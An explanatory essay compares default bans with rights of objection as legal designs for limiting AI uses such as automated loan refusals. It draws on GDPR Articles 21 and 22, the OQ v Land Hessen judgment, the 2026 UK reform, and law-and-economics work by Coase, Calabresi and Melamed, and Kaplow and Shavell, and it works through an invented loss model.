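# Default bans and rights of objection as ways to constrain AI

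## The two designs and the terms used to compare them

A legislator who wants to limit a risky use of artificial intelligence can choose between two basic designs. A default ban forbids the use unless a listed exception applies, such as consent, necessity or a licence. A right of objection allows the use until an affected person objects. Software designers face the same choice when they decide whether a phone's AI assistant can read the owner's messages only after the owner turns access on, or can read them until the owner turns it off. Either design can protect the same person against the same use, but they differ most when that person does nothing, because the use then goes ahead under a right of objection and stays forbidden under a default ban unless an exception applies.

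### A refused loan

A lender's software scores each online applicant on income, debts and payment history, and sends a refusal to anyone who scores below a cutoff. No employee sees the file. The refusal is a solely automated decision, meaning a decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement. The preamble to the EU's data protection law, the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), gives two examples of such decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and automated recruitment.

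Suppose the lender turns down 1,000 people this way in a year and ten of them object. The uptake rate, the share of entitled people who object or appeal, is 1 per cent. Under a right of objection, the other 990 refusals are lawful and stand. Unless an exception applies, a default ban makes all 1,000 refusals unlawful, whether or not anyone objects.

The lender has to organise itself differently under each design. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, explain the difference for the EU rule on automated decisions, which some lawyers have read as a ban and others as a right that people must exercise. If the rule is a ban, a firm that falls outside the exceptions risks a fine even if the automated decision did the person no harm. If it is a right, the firm may run its system freely, but staff must be able to decide without the system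 for anyone entitled to insist on it. The firm then breaks the law only if it denies such a person that alternative.

Many bans have an exception for people who agree to the use. Under such a ban, an applicant who doesn't respond has refused, whereas under a right of objection the same applicant has in effect accepted.

A ban entitles the 990 silent applicants only to a decision that a human takes part in, and that human may refuse the loan on the same facts. If the lender ignores the ban and no regulator checks, the silent applicants are in practice no better off than they would be with a right of objection.

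*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), arose from a real refusal of this kind. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, she went to court, and in October 2021 the German court referred questions to the CJEU. The CJEU answered in December 2023, more than five years after the complaint, but left the German court to decide whether a German statute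 authorised the scoring.

The CJEU held that the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions is a prohibition whose breach "does not need to be invoked individually". OQ still had to pursue the case for five years, because the authority responsible for enforcing the rule had found nothing wrong.

### Five separate choices

Her experience is a reason to split each design into parts. A "ban" or a "right of objection" combines several choices, and a legislator can make each one separately. The table shows how these choices are usually combined, using the lender as an example.

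| Choice | Default ban, usual form | Right of objection, usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first? | The lender, by finding an exception | The applicant, by objecting |
| Who must prove what? | The lender proves that an exception applies | The applicant gives reasons, and the lender may have to show stronger ones |
| Does the use pause during a dispute? | It should not have started without an exception | It carries on, unless the law adds a pause |
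| Can the applicant waive the protection? | Only if consent is an exception | Yes, by staying silent |
| Who enforces? | A regulator, with or without a complaint | The applicant, then a regulator or court |

None of these pairings is fixed. For example, EU law combines its ban with a general duty on the organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which the CJEU repeated in OQ's case. A country could enact the same ban without that duty, but the ban would then be much harder for an applicant to use. To show that a lender had broken it, she might have to prove that no employee had looked at her file, which only the lender knows.

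A pause on objection is a rule that the disputed use must stop while somebody decides the objection. Article 18 of the GDPR contains one. An objector can require an organisation to restrict its use of her data while it checks whether its reasons outweigh hers. The organisation may still store the data, but any other use requires her consent or one of a few other grounds, such as a legal claim or an important public interest. It must inform her before it lifts the restriction. The benefit depends on the kind of use. A pause helps a borrower whose bank rescores her every month to set her credit limit, but it does very little for an applicant whom the lender has already refused, because stopping the software does not reverse the refusal.

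A law can let people waive a protection only in some cases or only in part. The GDPR bans the processing of certain sensitive data, including data about health, religion and ethnic origin. A person can normally lift that ban by explicit consent, but the same article allows the EU or a member state to rule this out. A legislator can also make one layer of protection waivable but not the next. According to a legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, an applicant may consent to an automated decision but cannot waive the right to have a human review the result afterwards.

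A legislature could leave enforcement of a ban entirely to private lawsuits, or it could let a regulator fine firms that ignore objections. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides not to act on a request must explain why within a month and tell the person that she can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

### The right to object in Article 21

Article 21 of the GDPR is the EU's general right of objection, and it comes in a weaker and a stronger version.

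The weaker version covers data processing, including profiling, that an organisation justifies as a task in the public interest or under official authority, or as serving a "legitimate interest" of its own or of someone else. A person may object at any time, "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The burden of proof is then on the organisation, which must stop unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, rights and freedoms, or needs the data for legal claims. It has a month to report what it has done, and can extend this by two months if the requests are complex or numerous. If the objection succeeds, the person can also have the data erased.

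The stronger version of the right to object covers direct marketing, including any profiling connected with it. A person can object without giving grounds, and the organisation cannot refuse. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to object to processing of personal data* that the organisation must stop as soon as it receives the objection.

The article also requires an organisation to tell people about the right, clearly and apart from other information, no later than its first communication with them. People using online services may object by automated means, which could include a browser setting that sends the same refusal to every site. Objections to scientific, historical or statistical research also need personal grounds, and they fail if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

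For a loan applicant the right has a gap at the start. Article 21 does not reach processing that rests on consent or on the needs of a contract. A lender that scores applicants because it must do so before it can offer them a contract is outside the article, while a credit agency that supplies the score on the strength of its legitimate interests is inside it. The organisation's legal basis therefore settles whether the applicant can object at all, before anyone weighs her reasons. (She can withdraw a consent at any time, which has a similar effect for the future.)

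If the lender later uses her profile to advertise credit cards to her, she can stop it with one message, without giving a reason. Her right to stop the advertisements is absolute, but her right to stop the scoring that led the lender to refuse her loan is conditional at best. One possible reason is that a firm loses little when one person leaves a mailing list, whereas a credit register that people could leave at will would soon lack the bad debts it exists to record.

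### Three requests that go by the name of objection

In everyday speech a refused applicant who "objects" might be asking for any of three things.

She might refuse the automated process, whatever its result, and ask for a person to decide instead. She can do this before the software has run. This is the only one of the three that is strictly a right of objection, because it stops a use of AI that would otherwise go ahead. Article 21 provides a similar right, but as the commentary on Article 22 explains, it applies to profiling that prepares a decision, and a separate rule governs the fully automated decision itself.

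She might ask for human review of the software's decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), that the reviewer should have the relevant data, suitable training and the authority to change the result. The ICO distinguishes this "human intervention" from "human involvement", which is a person's part in the original decision. If that involvement was meaningful, the decision was never solely automated. A lender can't meet the duty by spot-checking a sample of refusals, because the applicant must be able to start the review.

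She might instead contest the outcome because she thinks it is wrong, perhaps because the lender recorded her income incorrectly or because someone else's debt appears under her name. She needs information to do this. In the ICO's example of a loan refusal, the applicant might have to know which data the system used, what period they covered and which risk factors it identified before she could challenge the decision.

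Review and contest both come after the decision. A law that guarantees them gives people a right to contest, meaning a right to have an existing decision reviewed and, if it is wrong, changed. Neither guarantees a different answer. According to the commentary on Article 22, a reviewer who examines the case properly may still confirm the refusal. In practice the requests overlap, and the ICO expects that someone who challenges a decision may in effect be explaining her view, asking for a human to intervene and contesting the result all at once.

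The distinction still matters when comparing laws. An applicant has no error to contest if her data are accurate and the software scored her as its designers intended. If she thinks a machine should not judge her at all, only a ban or a right to refuse the process would help her.

### Whose interest prevails

Economists and lawyers have older terms for these choices, from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). An entitlement is a legal decision about whose interest prevails when two conflict. Here the lender has an interest in deciding by machine and the applicant has an interest in a human decision. The law must favor one of these interests and then protect it, which Calabresi and Melamed describe three ways of doing.

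Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must get its holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. If the applicant holds the entitlement, the lender may use the machine only with her consent. A ban with a consent exception works this way.

Under a liability rule, anyone may take the entitlement by paying a price that a court or regulator sets. The lender could use a machine to refuse her without asking her permission, as long as it paid her that price, even if she would have held out for more.

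Under an inalienability rule, the holder cannot give up the entitlement even if she is willing. A ban on automated refusals with no consent exception would be an example.

Rights of objection fit this scheme less neatly. The veto over direct marketing works like a property rule, but only for people who have objected. The weaker right in Article 21 matches none of the three, since an organisation with compelling grounds may override the objector without getting her agreement or paying her.

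Calabresi and Melamed expected mixtures. Their example is a house, which its owner can normally sell or keep, which the government can take for a set price, and which the owner cannot validly sell while drunk. Laws on automated decisions are similarly mixed. The GDPR bans these decisions by default but allows exceptions. A lender that relies on the exceptions for consent or contractual necessity must offer human review and a chance to contest the decision, so the same article contains both a ban and a right to contest.

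In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes a change to UK law that took effect on 5 February 2026 as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the amended chapter of the UK GDPR, *Rights of the data subject*, a lender may generally refuse applicants by machine, provided that it informs them about the decision, lets them respond, and gives them human review and a way to contest the result. None of these four safeguards is a right to refuse an automated decision in advance. The ban remains for sensitive data, so a lender whose software also draws on an applicant's health records may not refuse her by machine unless she has explicitly consented or the decision meets a narrow test of substantial public interest.

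## Transaction costs: who pays when the law forbids and when it permits

In February 2026 the UK switched its default for most automated decisions from forbidden to allowed. In economic theory, the effect of such a switch depends on how easily the people concerned can agree to reverse it. If a lender and an applicant could bargain at no cost, an applicant who badly wanted a human decision could get one under either law. In practice they face transaction costs, which are the time, money and effort needed to find, bargain with, object to or sue another party. Much of the economic case for a default ban or a right of objection depends on which side can bear these costs more easily.

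### The rancher and the farmer

The argument began with the economist Ronald Coase, who held in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm runs both ways. Stopping a factory's smoke protects the neighbours but hurts the factory, so the law has to choose which of them will bear a loss. Economists of his day usually thought of the smoke as a harm that the owner did to the neighbours, and they proposed to make the owner pay damages, pay a tax or move elsewhere.

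His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three destroy six. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer adds $3 of damage. If the rancher must pay for damage, he keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so the herd is the same size under both laws, and the law only affects which neighbour is richer.

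Sometimes the cheapest remedy is for the victim to move. Coase imagines a field that earns the farmer $2 a year after costs, where the cattle would do $3 of damage. A rancher who is liable for the damage would pay up to $3 for the farmer to leave the field unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything above $2.

The same reasoning applies to a loan application. Suppose a machine decision saves the lender £20, and the applicant would pay up to £30 to have a person decide instead. If the law bans machine decisions unless the applicant consents, the lender will offer her at most £20 to agree, she will refuse, and a person will decide. If the law allows them without her consent, she can pay the lender £25 to have a person decide, and both are better off. If a human decision is worth only £10 to her, the lender will use the machine under either law.

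Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, separates two claims in this argument. The first is that rational people who can transact for free will use resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. The second is that they will use resources the same way, whoever holds the rights at the start. This claim needs more assumptions, including that a lack of wealth does not limit what people can offer. Calabresi and Melamed similarly point out that a person who has to buy silence is poorer than one who already owns it, and may therefore end up with less of it.

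This matters for lending, because people who apply for loans are often short of cash. An applicant might refuse £20 to give up a human decision but not have £25 to buy one. She would then get a human decision under a ban and a machine decision under a permission, even if bargaining cost nothing.

Coase called it a very unrealistic assumption that transactions cost nothing. People have to find each other, explain their terms, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain from the deal, they make no deal, and the outcome depends on whether the law banned or permitted the activity to begin with. A ban may then stop an activity that everyone would have agreed to continue, or a permission may let one continue that its victims would have paid to end.

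He thought that direct regulation could improve on bargaining where many people were involved, as with smoke. But he warned that officials make mistakes, face political pressure and apply general rules to cases that don't fit them. He believed that economists overestimated the benefits of regulation, but said that only detailed study of how markets, firms and governments handle such problems could show how far regulation should go.

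### Four rules for one decision

Calabresi and Melamed asked what a legislator should do when bargaining is costly. Their example is a polluter, Taney, and a neighbour, Marshall. Legal writers already recognised three ways to settle the conflict, and Calabresi and Melamed added a fourth. The table applies all four to the lender.

| Rule | Pollution | Automated loan decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taney may pollute only if Marshall agrees | The lender may use the machine only if the applicant agrees |
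| 2 | Taney may pollute but must pay Marshall damages | The lender may use the machine but must pay the applicant a sum set by a court or regulator |
| 3 | Taney may pollute unless Marshall pays him to stop | The lender may use the machine unless the applicant pays it to stop |
| 4 | Marshall may stop the pollution but must compensate Taney | The applicant may insist on a person but must pay a fee set by a regulator |

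Rule 1 is the property rule behind a default ban that consent can lift. A ban that consent cannot lift falls outside the table.

A right of objection combines rules 1 and 3. Until the applicant objects, the lender may use the machine, as under rule 3. Once she objects, the lender needs her agreement, as under rule 1, and she owes the lender nothing for objecting. A right of objection is therefore a property rule that protects only the people who invoke it, provided that the organisation cannot override their objections.

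Objecting is free of charge but takes effort, which a later economic theory treats as a price. Ayres's *Legal entitlements as auctions* describes a liability rule as an option to take an entitlement at a set price, and a property rule as the same option at a price so high that almost nobody uses it. In these terms, an applicant with a right of objection holds an option to stop the AI, and her price is the time she spends finding the form, filling it in and waiting for a reply. A lender can raise that price by putting the form five menus deep.

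The lender also has the option of breaking a ban and risking the fine. If the fine is £1 million and the chance of getting caught is 1 in 100, breaking the ban costs the lender £10,000 on average. A lender that would save more than that has a financial reason to break the ban, which then works as a liability rule with a low price. Calabresi and Melamed use this reasoning to explain why criminal law adds a penalty beyond the value of what a thief stole. A thief who only had to pay that value could turn anyone's property rule into a liability rule.

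### Many applicants and one lender

Bargaining becomes much harder as the number of people grows. Calabresi and Melamed imagine one polluter and 10,000 neighbours. If the law allows the pollution, the neighbours must pool their money to pay the polluter to stop, and each of them has a reason to let the others pay. If the law forbids it, the polluter must buy the agreement of all 10,000, and any of them can hold out for more money.

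They illustrate this with a town that wants to turn a tract of land into a park. The land has 1,000 owners, who each value their plot at $8,000. The town has 100,000 citizens, who would each pay $100 for the park. The park is worth $10 million to the town and would cost the owners $8 million. The town may still not get the park, because owners may demand more than $10,000 each in the hope of capturing the $2 million surplus, and citizens may understate what the park is worth to them.

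Automated decisions about individuals differ from this example because one person's refusal need not block anyone else. A lender can score the applicants who consent and send the others to its staff. It already communicates with every applicant, so it can ask for consent by adding a question to its form. Holdouts have more power over a system that needs everybody's data, such as a credit register.

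Applicants, however, rarely know each other. Suppose the lender's software confuses people who share a surname and wrongly refuses some of them. The first applicant to get this fixed helps everyone who applies after her but bears the whole cost of the complaint, so each applicant would do better if someone else complained.

Calabresi and Melamed argue that when only one side can easily buy an entitlement, the law should give it to the other side, unless legislators are sure that the other side could avoid the harm more cheaply. If legislators guess wrong, the side that can easily buy the entitlement can correct the mistake by buying it. With one lender and thousands of applicants, this rule favours a default ban that consent can lift.

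Failure to object is especially harmful when many people each lose a small amount. Suppose that objecting takes £50 worth of someone's time and half of all objections succeed. A person who has lost £60 can expect to recover £30 on average, which is less than objecting costs her. If 100,000 people have each lost £60, the total loss is £6 million, but no one has a financial reason to object. A person who has lost £2,000, however, can expect to recover £1,000 for £50 of effort. If she doesn't object, the cost is probably not the main reason. She may not know that a machine refused her, or that she can object.

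A weakness of a ban with a consent exception is that consent may be too easy to get. Buying the entitlement corrects a legislator's mistake only if the seller knows what she is selling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls consent "legally necessary and behaviourally insufficient", and treats duties that apply regardless of consent as the backstop. If applicants tick a consent box without reading it, the lender gets the entitlement for almost nothing. People who would have stayed silent under a right of objection then tick the box under the ban, so the two designs have much the same effect.

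### Setting a price instead

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that a liability rule often controls harm better than a ban or a permission. They summarize the reasoning in *Do liability rules facilitate bargaining?* (1995), starting with a case where the parties can't bargain. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes will go ahead only when its gain is greater than the harm. A ban would stop some activities worth more than the harm they do, and a permission would allow some worth less.

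Courts often can't measure each victim's loss, but Kaplow and Shavell conclude that damages set at the average harm still do better than either property rule. Suppose that machine decisions cause an average harm of £10 per applicant, and that one lender gains £25 per decision while another gains £4. If both have to pay £10 per decision, the first will continue and the second will stop, which is the efficient result. A ban would stop the first lender as well, while a permission would let the second continue. The regulator has to estimate the average harm, but not each lender's gain.

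In *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, Kaplow and Shavell (1996) examine externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on other people, such as pollution. For some important ones, they find that making the polluter pay damages or a tax works better than a property rule, a category in which they place much regulation. This holds even when damages are based on limited information. They also explain why the law generally protects possessions with property rules.

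The argument is strong in theory but depends on the firm paying. In their 1995 article Kaplow and Shavell set aside the cost of litigation. Calabresi and Melamed had warned that the cost of telling injured people about their rights and getting them into court might be prohibitive. If only 1 in 100 harmed applicants claims, the lender pays for 1 per cent of the harm, and the price hardly affects its behaviour. A regulator could avoid this problem by collecting a charge on every decision, but the applicants would receive the money only if the law required the regulator to pass it on.

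*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), which applies Calabresi and Melamed's categories to data law, classifies the GDPR's right to compensation as a liability rule. The right covers only damage from processing that infringes the regulation, so a lender that harms people while complying with the regulation owes them nothing under this right.

### Bargaining with private information

Bargaining can also fail between two parties because each knows things the other does not. A seller has reason to exaggerate what her right is worth to her, and a buyer to understate what it is worth to him. Ayres and Talley, in *Solomonic Bargaining* (1995), treat this private information as a transaction cost and argue that a liability rule can reduce it.

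Suppose a developer may train an AI model on a publisher's archive without permission if it pays fixed damages of £100,000. A publisher that values its control of the archive at £150,000 would lose by this, so it might offer the developer money to stay away. A publisher that values control at £60,000 would be happy to sell, and might offer a licence for £80,000 if it fears that the developer won't pay £100,000. The developer can therefore infer from the kind of offer whether the publisher values control at more or less than £100,000. Under a property rule, both publishers would be sellers and would have a reason to exaggerate how much they value control.

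Kaplow and Shavell doubted this explanation. Suppose that without bargaining a liability rule produces welfare of $90 and a property rule produces $70, and that perfect bargaining would bring both to $100. If people complete only half of the worthwhile deals, welfare rises by $5 to $95 under the liability rule and by $15 to $85 under the property rule. On this view the liability rule does better because it starts from a higher level of welfare, not because it helps people to trade.

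In their answer, *Distinguishing between consensual and nonconsensual advantages of liability rules*, Ayres and Talley concede that their original example did not separate the head start from any improvement in bargaining. They maintain that liability rules might still encourage trade, but claim only that this is possible. Both pairs of writers reject the judge and scholar Richard Posner's view that property rules are always more efficient when transaction costs are low. *Optional Law in Property* records a different objection from property scholars, who say that this literature's examples do not come from property law and that property rules should remain the default there.

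The dispute matters little to someone filling in an online loan form, because she can't negotiate with the lender. It matters more to a publisher and an AI developer, which can both afford to negotiate.

### Rights that nobody can sell

All these arguments assume that a person should be able to give up her entitlement if she wants to. Calabresi and Melamed offer several reasons a legislator might forbid this.

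One reason to ban a sale is harm to third parties. If Taney sells his land to a polluter, his neighbours suffer, but there are too many of them to organise and pay him not to sell. The state could tax such sales by the amount of the harm. If the tax would be so high that no one would pay it, banning the sale saves the state the work of calculating it. A second reason is harm that nobody can value in money in an acceptable way. Calabresi and Melamed call such harms "moralisms", and their example is the distress people feel when someone else sells himself into slavery.

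A ban can also protect people from their own choices. Calabresi and Melamed compare one kind of ban to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast because he knew he would be tempted. An applicant who needs money by Friday will probably agree to anything on the form. On a calmer day she might support a law that voids such agreements. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish this from true paternalism, in which other people decide they know better than she does what is good for her.

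They also warn that such rules make some groups richer and others poorer, and that this may be the real motive. Their example is zoning that preserves open space, supposedly to help the poor, but also makes suburban housing more expensive. A law that forbade loan applicants to accept machine decisions would similarly help banks with many branch staff compete with online lenders that have few.

A law can also restrict some transfers and allow others. In *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985), the legal economist Susan Rose-Ackerman distinguished restrictions on selling an entitlement from restrictions on giving it away. Many countries, for instance, let people donate a kidney but not sell one. A law on automated decisions could likewise let an applicant agree to a machine decision but forbid the lender to offer her a lower interest rate for agreeing. That would protect poorer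 applicants from pressure to sell, but deny them a discount that some might want. The GDPR's right to withdraw consent is another partial limit, because it stops an applicant from giving up the protection permanently.

### Comparing the losses

The small model below, which uses invented numbers, helps show when each design costs society more. In it, a system makes decisions about many people, harming some and slightly benefiting the rest.

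| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | People affected | 100,000 |
| h | Share of them harmed | 5% |
| L | Loss to each harmed person | £2,000 |
| G | Gain to each other person | £20 |
| x | Share of good uses that exceptions let through | 50% |
| y | Share of harmful uses that exceptions let through | 0% |
| A | Cost of running the exceptions | £200,000 |
| k | Uptake rate among harmed people | 10% |
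| s | Share of objections that succeed | 50% |
| c | Cost of making an objection | £50 |

The loss under a default ban has three parts:

Ban loss = (1 − x)·N·(1 − h)·G + y·N·h·L + A

The total loss from a ban is the benefit people miss because it blocks good uses, plus the harm from bad uses that get through the exceptions, plus the cost of running the exceptions. In the example, 95,000 people could each gain £20 and the ban blocks half of those uses, so people miss £950,000 in benefits. No harmful uses get through, so adding the £200,000 for running the exceptions gives a total loss of £1.15 million.

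Under a right of objection the good uses all go ahead, so the loss falls entirely on the people harmed:

Objection loss = N·h·[(1 − k·s)·L + k·c]

A harmed person objects with probability k and succeeds with probability s, so she recovers her loss with probability k·s. In the example this is 5 per cent, which leaves an average loss of £1,900. One harmed person in ten spends £50 on objecting, which adds £5 to the average. At £1,905 each, the 5,000 people harmed lose about £9.53 million in total, more than eight times the loss under the ban.

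Now suppose that the system harms only 0.5 per cent of people, and everything else stays the same. The ban blocks slightly more good uses and costs about £1.20 million. The right of objection becomes the cheaper design, at about £0.95 million, because only 500 of the 100,000 people are harmed. The two designs cost the same when the system harms about 0.63 per cent of people. A legislator would need a fairly accurate estimate of the error rate to choose between them near that point.

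Under Kaplow and Shavell's alternative, the lender would keep all the gains and pay a charge on every decision equal to the average harm. When 5 per cent of people are harmed, the average harm is £100 per decision and the average gain is £19, so the lender would stop using the system.

| Design | Loss if 5% are harmed | Loss if 0.5% are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Default ban with exceptions | £1.15m | £1.20m |
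| Right of objection | £9.53m | £0.95m |
| Charge equal to average harm | £1.90m | £1.00m |

When 0.5 per cent are harmed, the average harm falls to £10 and the lender carries on. The charge is far better than a right of objection in the first case and close to the cheapest design in the second, though it is the cheapest in neither. These figures exclude the cost of collecting the charge.

At the 5 per cent harm rate, a higher uptake rate alone would not bring the loss under a right of objection below the loss under a ban. Even if every harmed person objected, half of the objections would fail and the loss would be £5.25 million. If every objection also succeeded, the loss would drop to £250,000, well below the ban's. A legislator who wants to rely on objections therefore has to ensure that they succeed, as well as making them easy.

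The ban's good result depends heavily on its exceptions. The example generously assumes that they let through half of the good uses and none of the harmful ones. If they also let through half of the harmful uses, the ban's loss at the 5 per cent harm rate rises to £6.15 million. That is still below the loss under a right of objection, but a ban with no exceptions would lose only £1.9 million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly describes exemptions as the weakest point of the duties it proposes. At the lower harm rate, the ban again becomes cheaper than the right of objection if its exceptions let through a little over 62 per cent of good uses and still no harmful ones.

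### Software that objects for people

AI agents could reduce the cost of objecting by sending objections on their users' behalf. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. They also expect new problems, including congestion and prices that are harder to compare, and leave the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question. A lender could face such congestion if it received 100,000 automated objections in a day.

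*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes how AI agents might license creative work. They would find each other through standard protocols and agree on prices under terms their owners had set in advance. The work would stay private by default, and a buyer's agent could reach it only through the owner's agent. The scheme thus combines low transaction costs with a default ban that the software enforces. The article also warns that agents could cause market failures of their own.

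If every harmed person in the model uses an agent that makes objecting free, but half of the objections fail, the loss at the 5 per cent harm rate is £5 million, more than four times the loss under the ban.

Some conflicts would remain even if bargaining cost nothing. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much because each ignores the harm it does to the others through the product market. A firm's bargain with its own workers can't solve this, because much of the harm falls on other firms. An agreement among all the firms would cover that harm, but each firm would gain by breaking it.

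### What the model leaves out

The model adds up losses without regard to who bears them. In the first example, the ban costs about 47,500 people £20 each, and someone must also pay to run the exceptions. Under the right of objection, about 4,750 people lose £2,000 each. Many people would prefer the ban even if the two totals were equal, because losing £2,000 can mean missing the rent and losing £20 usually does not.

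The model also treats the harm rate as fixed, although the law can change it. A lender might correct its software if it faces many successful objections, or if it has to prove the software's accuracy to qualify for an exception. The model also assumes that firms obey the ban. A lender that ignores the ban has the same effect as an exception that lets harmful uses through. At the 5 per cent harm rate, about 84 per cent of harmful uses would have to go ahead through violations or exceptions before the ban lost as much as the right of objection.

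Finally, the model includes only financial losses. By this measure, an applicant whom the machine correctly refuses on accurate data has lost nothing. She may still feel that a person should have looked at her case before turning her down, but a regulator who calculated L from her bank statements would leave that out.

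## Information: who knows enough to object or to grant an exception

Even people who could easily make the effort to object may stay silent because they don't know there is anything to object to. A lender knows how its software works and can measure how often it makes mistakes, while the applicant sees only the result. Economists call this an information asymmetry. It weakens a right of objection because the side that knows less has to act. A default ban shifts the problem to the authority that drafts the rule and grants exceptions, and that authority may not know much either.

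### Four things an applicant must know

To object effectively, an applicant must know that a decision was made about her, that a machine made it, that it was wrong, and where to complain. In the loan example, she may not learn any of these things.

A loan applicant will notice a refusal, but she may not notice that the software offered her a loan at 14 per cent interest when a similar applicant got 9 per cent, because 14 per cent looks to her like the lender's ordinary rate.

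She may also not realise that the decision was automated. The letter could come from "the lending team", and the score behind it from a company she has never dealt with.

The hardest thing for a loan applicant to find out is usually whether the decision was wrong. If someone else's debt appears under her name, she can spot it by asking for her file. But if the software gives too much weight to her postcode, her file will look normal. Only a comparison with many other applicants would reveal the fault, and she lacks the lender's access to their records.

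Finally, she has to choose between the lender, the credit agency, a regulator and a court. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey of 519 social media users about the removal of online content. Many of the 230 who had appealed had trouble with the process. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users complained that they never got an answer.

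Each gap in knowledge reduces the number of people who can object. Suppose that 90 per cent of wrongly treated loan applicants know about the decision, half of those know that a machine made it, a fifth of those can tell that it was wrong, and half of those know where to complain. Only 4.5 per cent could then object, even if objecting took no money or effort. If the lender told everyone that it used a machine and where to complain, the figure would rise to 18 per cent. It could not rise much further unless more people could recognise an error.

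### Penalty defaults

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner suggested a way to draw out hidden information. When a contract doesn't cover some question, courts fill the gap with a default rule, which the parties could have replaced with a term of their own. The usual advice was to pick the rule that most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes pick what they called a penalty default, a rule that the better-informed party does not want, so that this party has to reveal what it knows to get a different one.

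One example is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the miller had not told the carrier about the special circumstances. Under this rule, a miller who would lose a lot from a delay has a reason to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. If carriers had to pay for every loss, the same miller could keep quiet and pay the ordinary price.

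A default ban can work as a penalty default, which gives a lender a reason to reveal what it knows. Suppose the law forbids automated refusals unless a lender shows that fewer than 2 per cent of them are wrong. A lender with an error rate of 1 per cent will want to prove it, and the regulator will be suspicious of a lender that never applies for the exception. Under a right of objection, lenders gain little by measuring their errors, and publishing them might only attract objections.

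The applicant knows some facts best, such as a new job that doesn't yet appear in her records. It makes sense to expect her to supply those, but not the software's error rate.

The design works only if the lender cannot escape the ban without disclosing anything, as it could if a ticked consent box were enough. Somebody must also check the figures, since a lender could test its software on easy cases. Even then, a small lender with accurate software might be unable to afford the test and would remain under the ban.

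### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared safety rules that apply before any harm occurs with lawsuits afterwards, and identified four factors that should determine the choice between them.

A firm often understands its own risks better than a regulator does. If it has to pay for the harm it causes, it can choose sensible precautions itself, whereas a regulator might demand too many or too few. This favours liability over regulation, except where understanding a risk takes research or expertise that a regulator is more likely to have.

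Regulation can be preferable to liability when a firm couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. A start-up with assets of £1 million that might cause £10 million of harm can lose only £1 million, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to be careful.

The chance of escaping suit can do the same. Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly among them, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to its source.

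The last factor, administrative cost, generally favours liability, because courts get involved only after harm occurs, while a regulator must supervise careful and careless firms alike.

In automated lending, some of these factors favor liability and others favor regulation. The lender knows most about its software, and a large bank can afford to pay damages. But applicants who can't tell that they were wrongly refused will rarely sue, so the lender has little reason to use its knowledge for their benefit. Shavell concluded that neither approach is generally best on its own and that society should often use both.

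Someone who objects successfully usually gets a new decision rather than damages, so the lender's ability to pay matters less under a right of objection than under liability. The chance that the victim never acts matters equally under both.

### Unlawfulness by default

Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, propose reversing the usual presumption that a firm's AI is legal until somebody finds a problem. Under their "unlawfulness by default", a developer would first assess its own system's risks and certify the result. If the assessment showed a high risk, the developer would need approval from a strict regulator, such as a data protection authority, before launch. The developer would have to prove that the system was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its legal basis and purposes were legitimate.

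A later version of the proposal, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), turns this into a licence with five criteria: security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. Malgieri and Pasquale use the GDPR's general principles to spell out what these criteria require. A lender would have to show, for example, that it used only the data it needed, that the data were correct and up to date, that the software suited its purpose, and that applicants could contest a decision in practice.

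They distinguish this justification, which requires a standard and proof that the decision meets it, from an explanation, which describes how a system reached its decision. A lender that tells an applicant "Your debts are too high for your income" has explained a refusal. To justify it, the lender would also have to show that this ratio helps predict missed payments and that the law allows lenders to refuse people on that ground.

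A right of objection may be useless to someone who doesn't know what a system can infer. In one example, researchers studied people who had searched for information about Parkinson's disease on Bing, and machine learning detected tremors in their mouse movements that no human observer could have seen. Few people know that websites can record how smoothly they move a mouse, so few would think to object. Under the proposal, a health care provider might get a licence to use such patterns for early diagnosis, while a firm that wanted to discriminate against likely patients would not.

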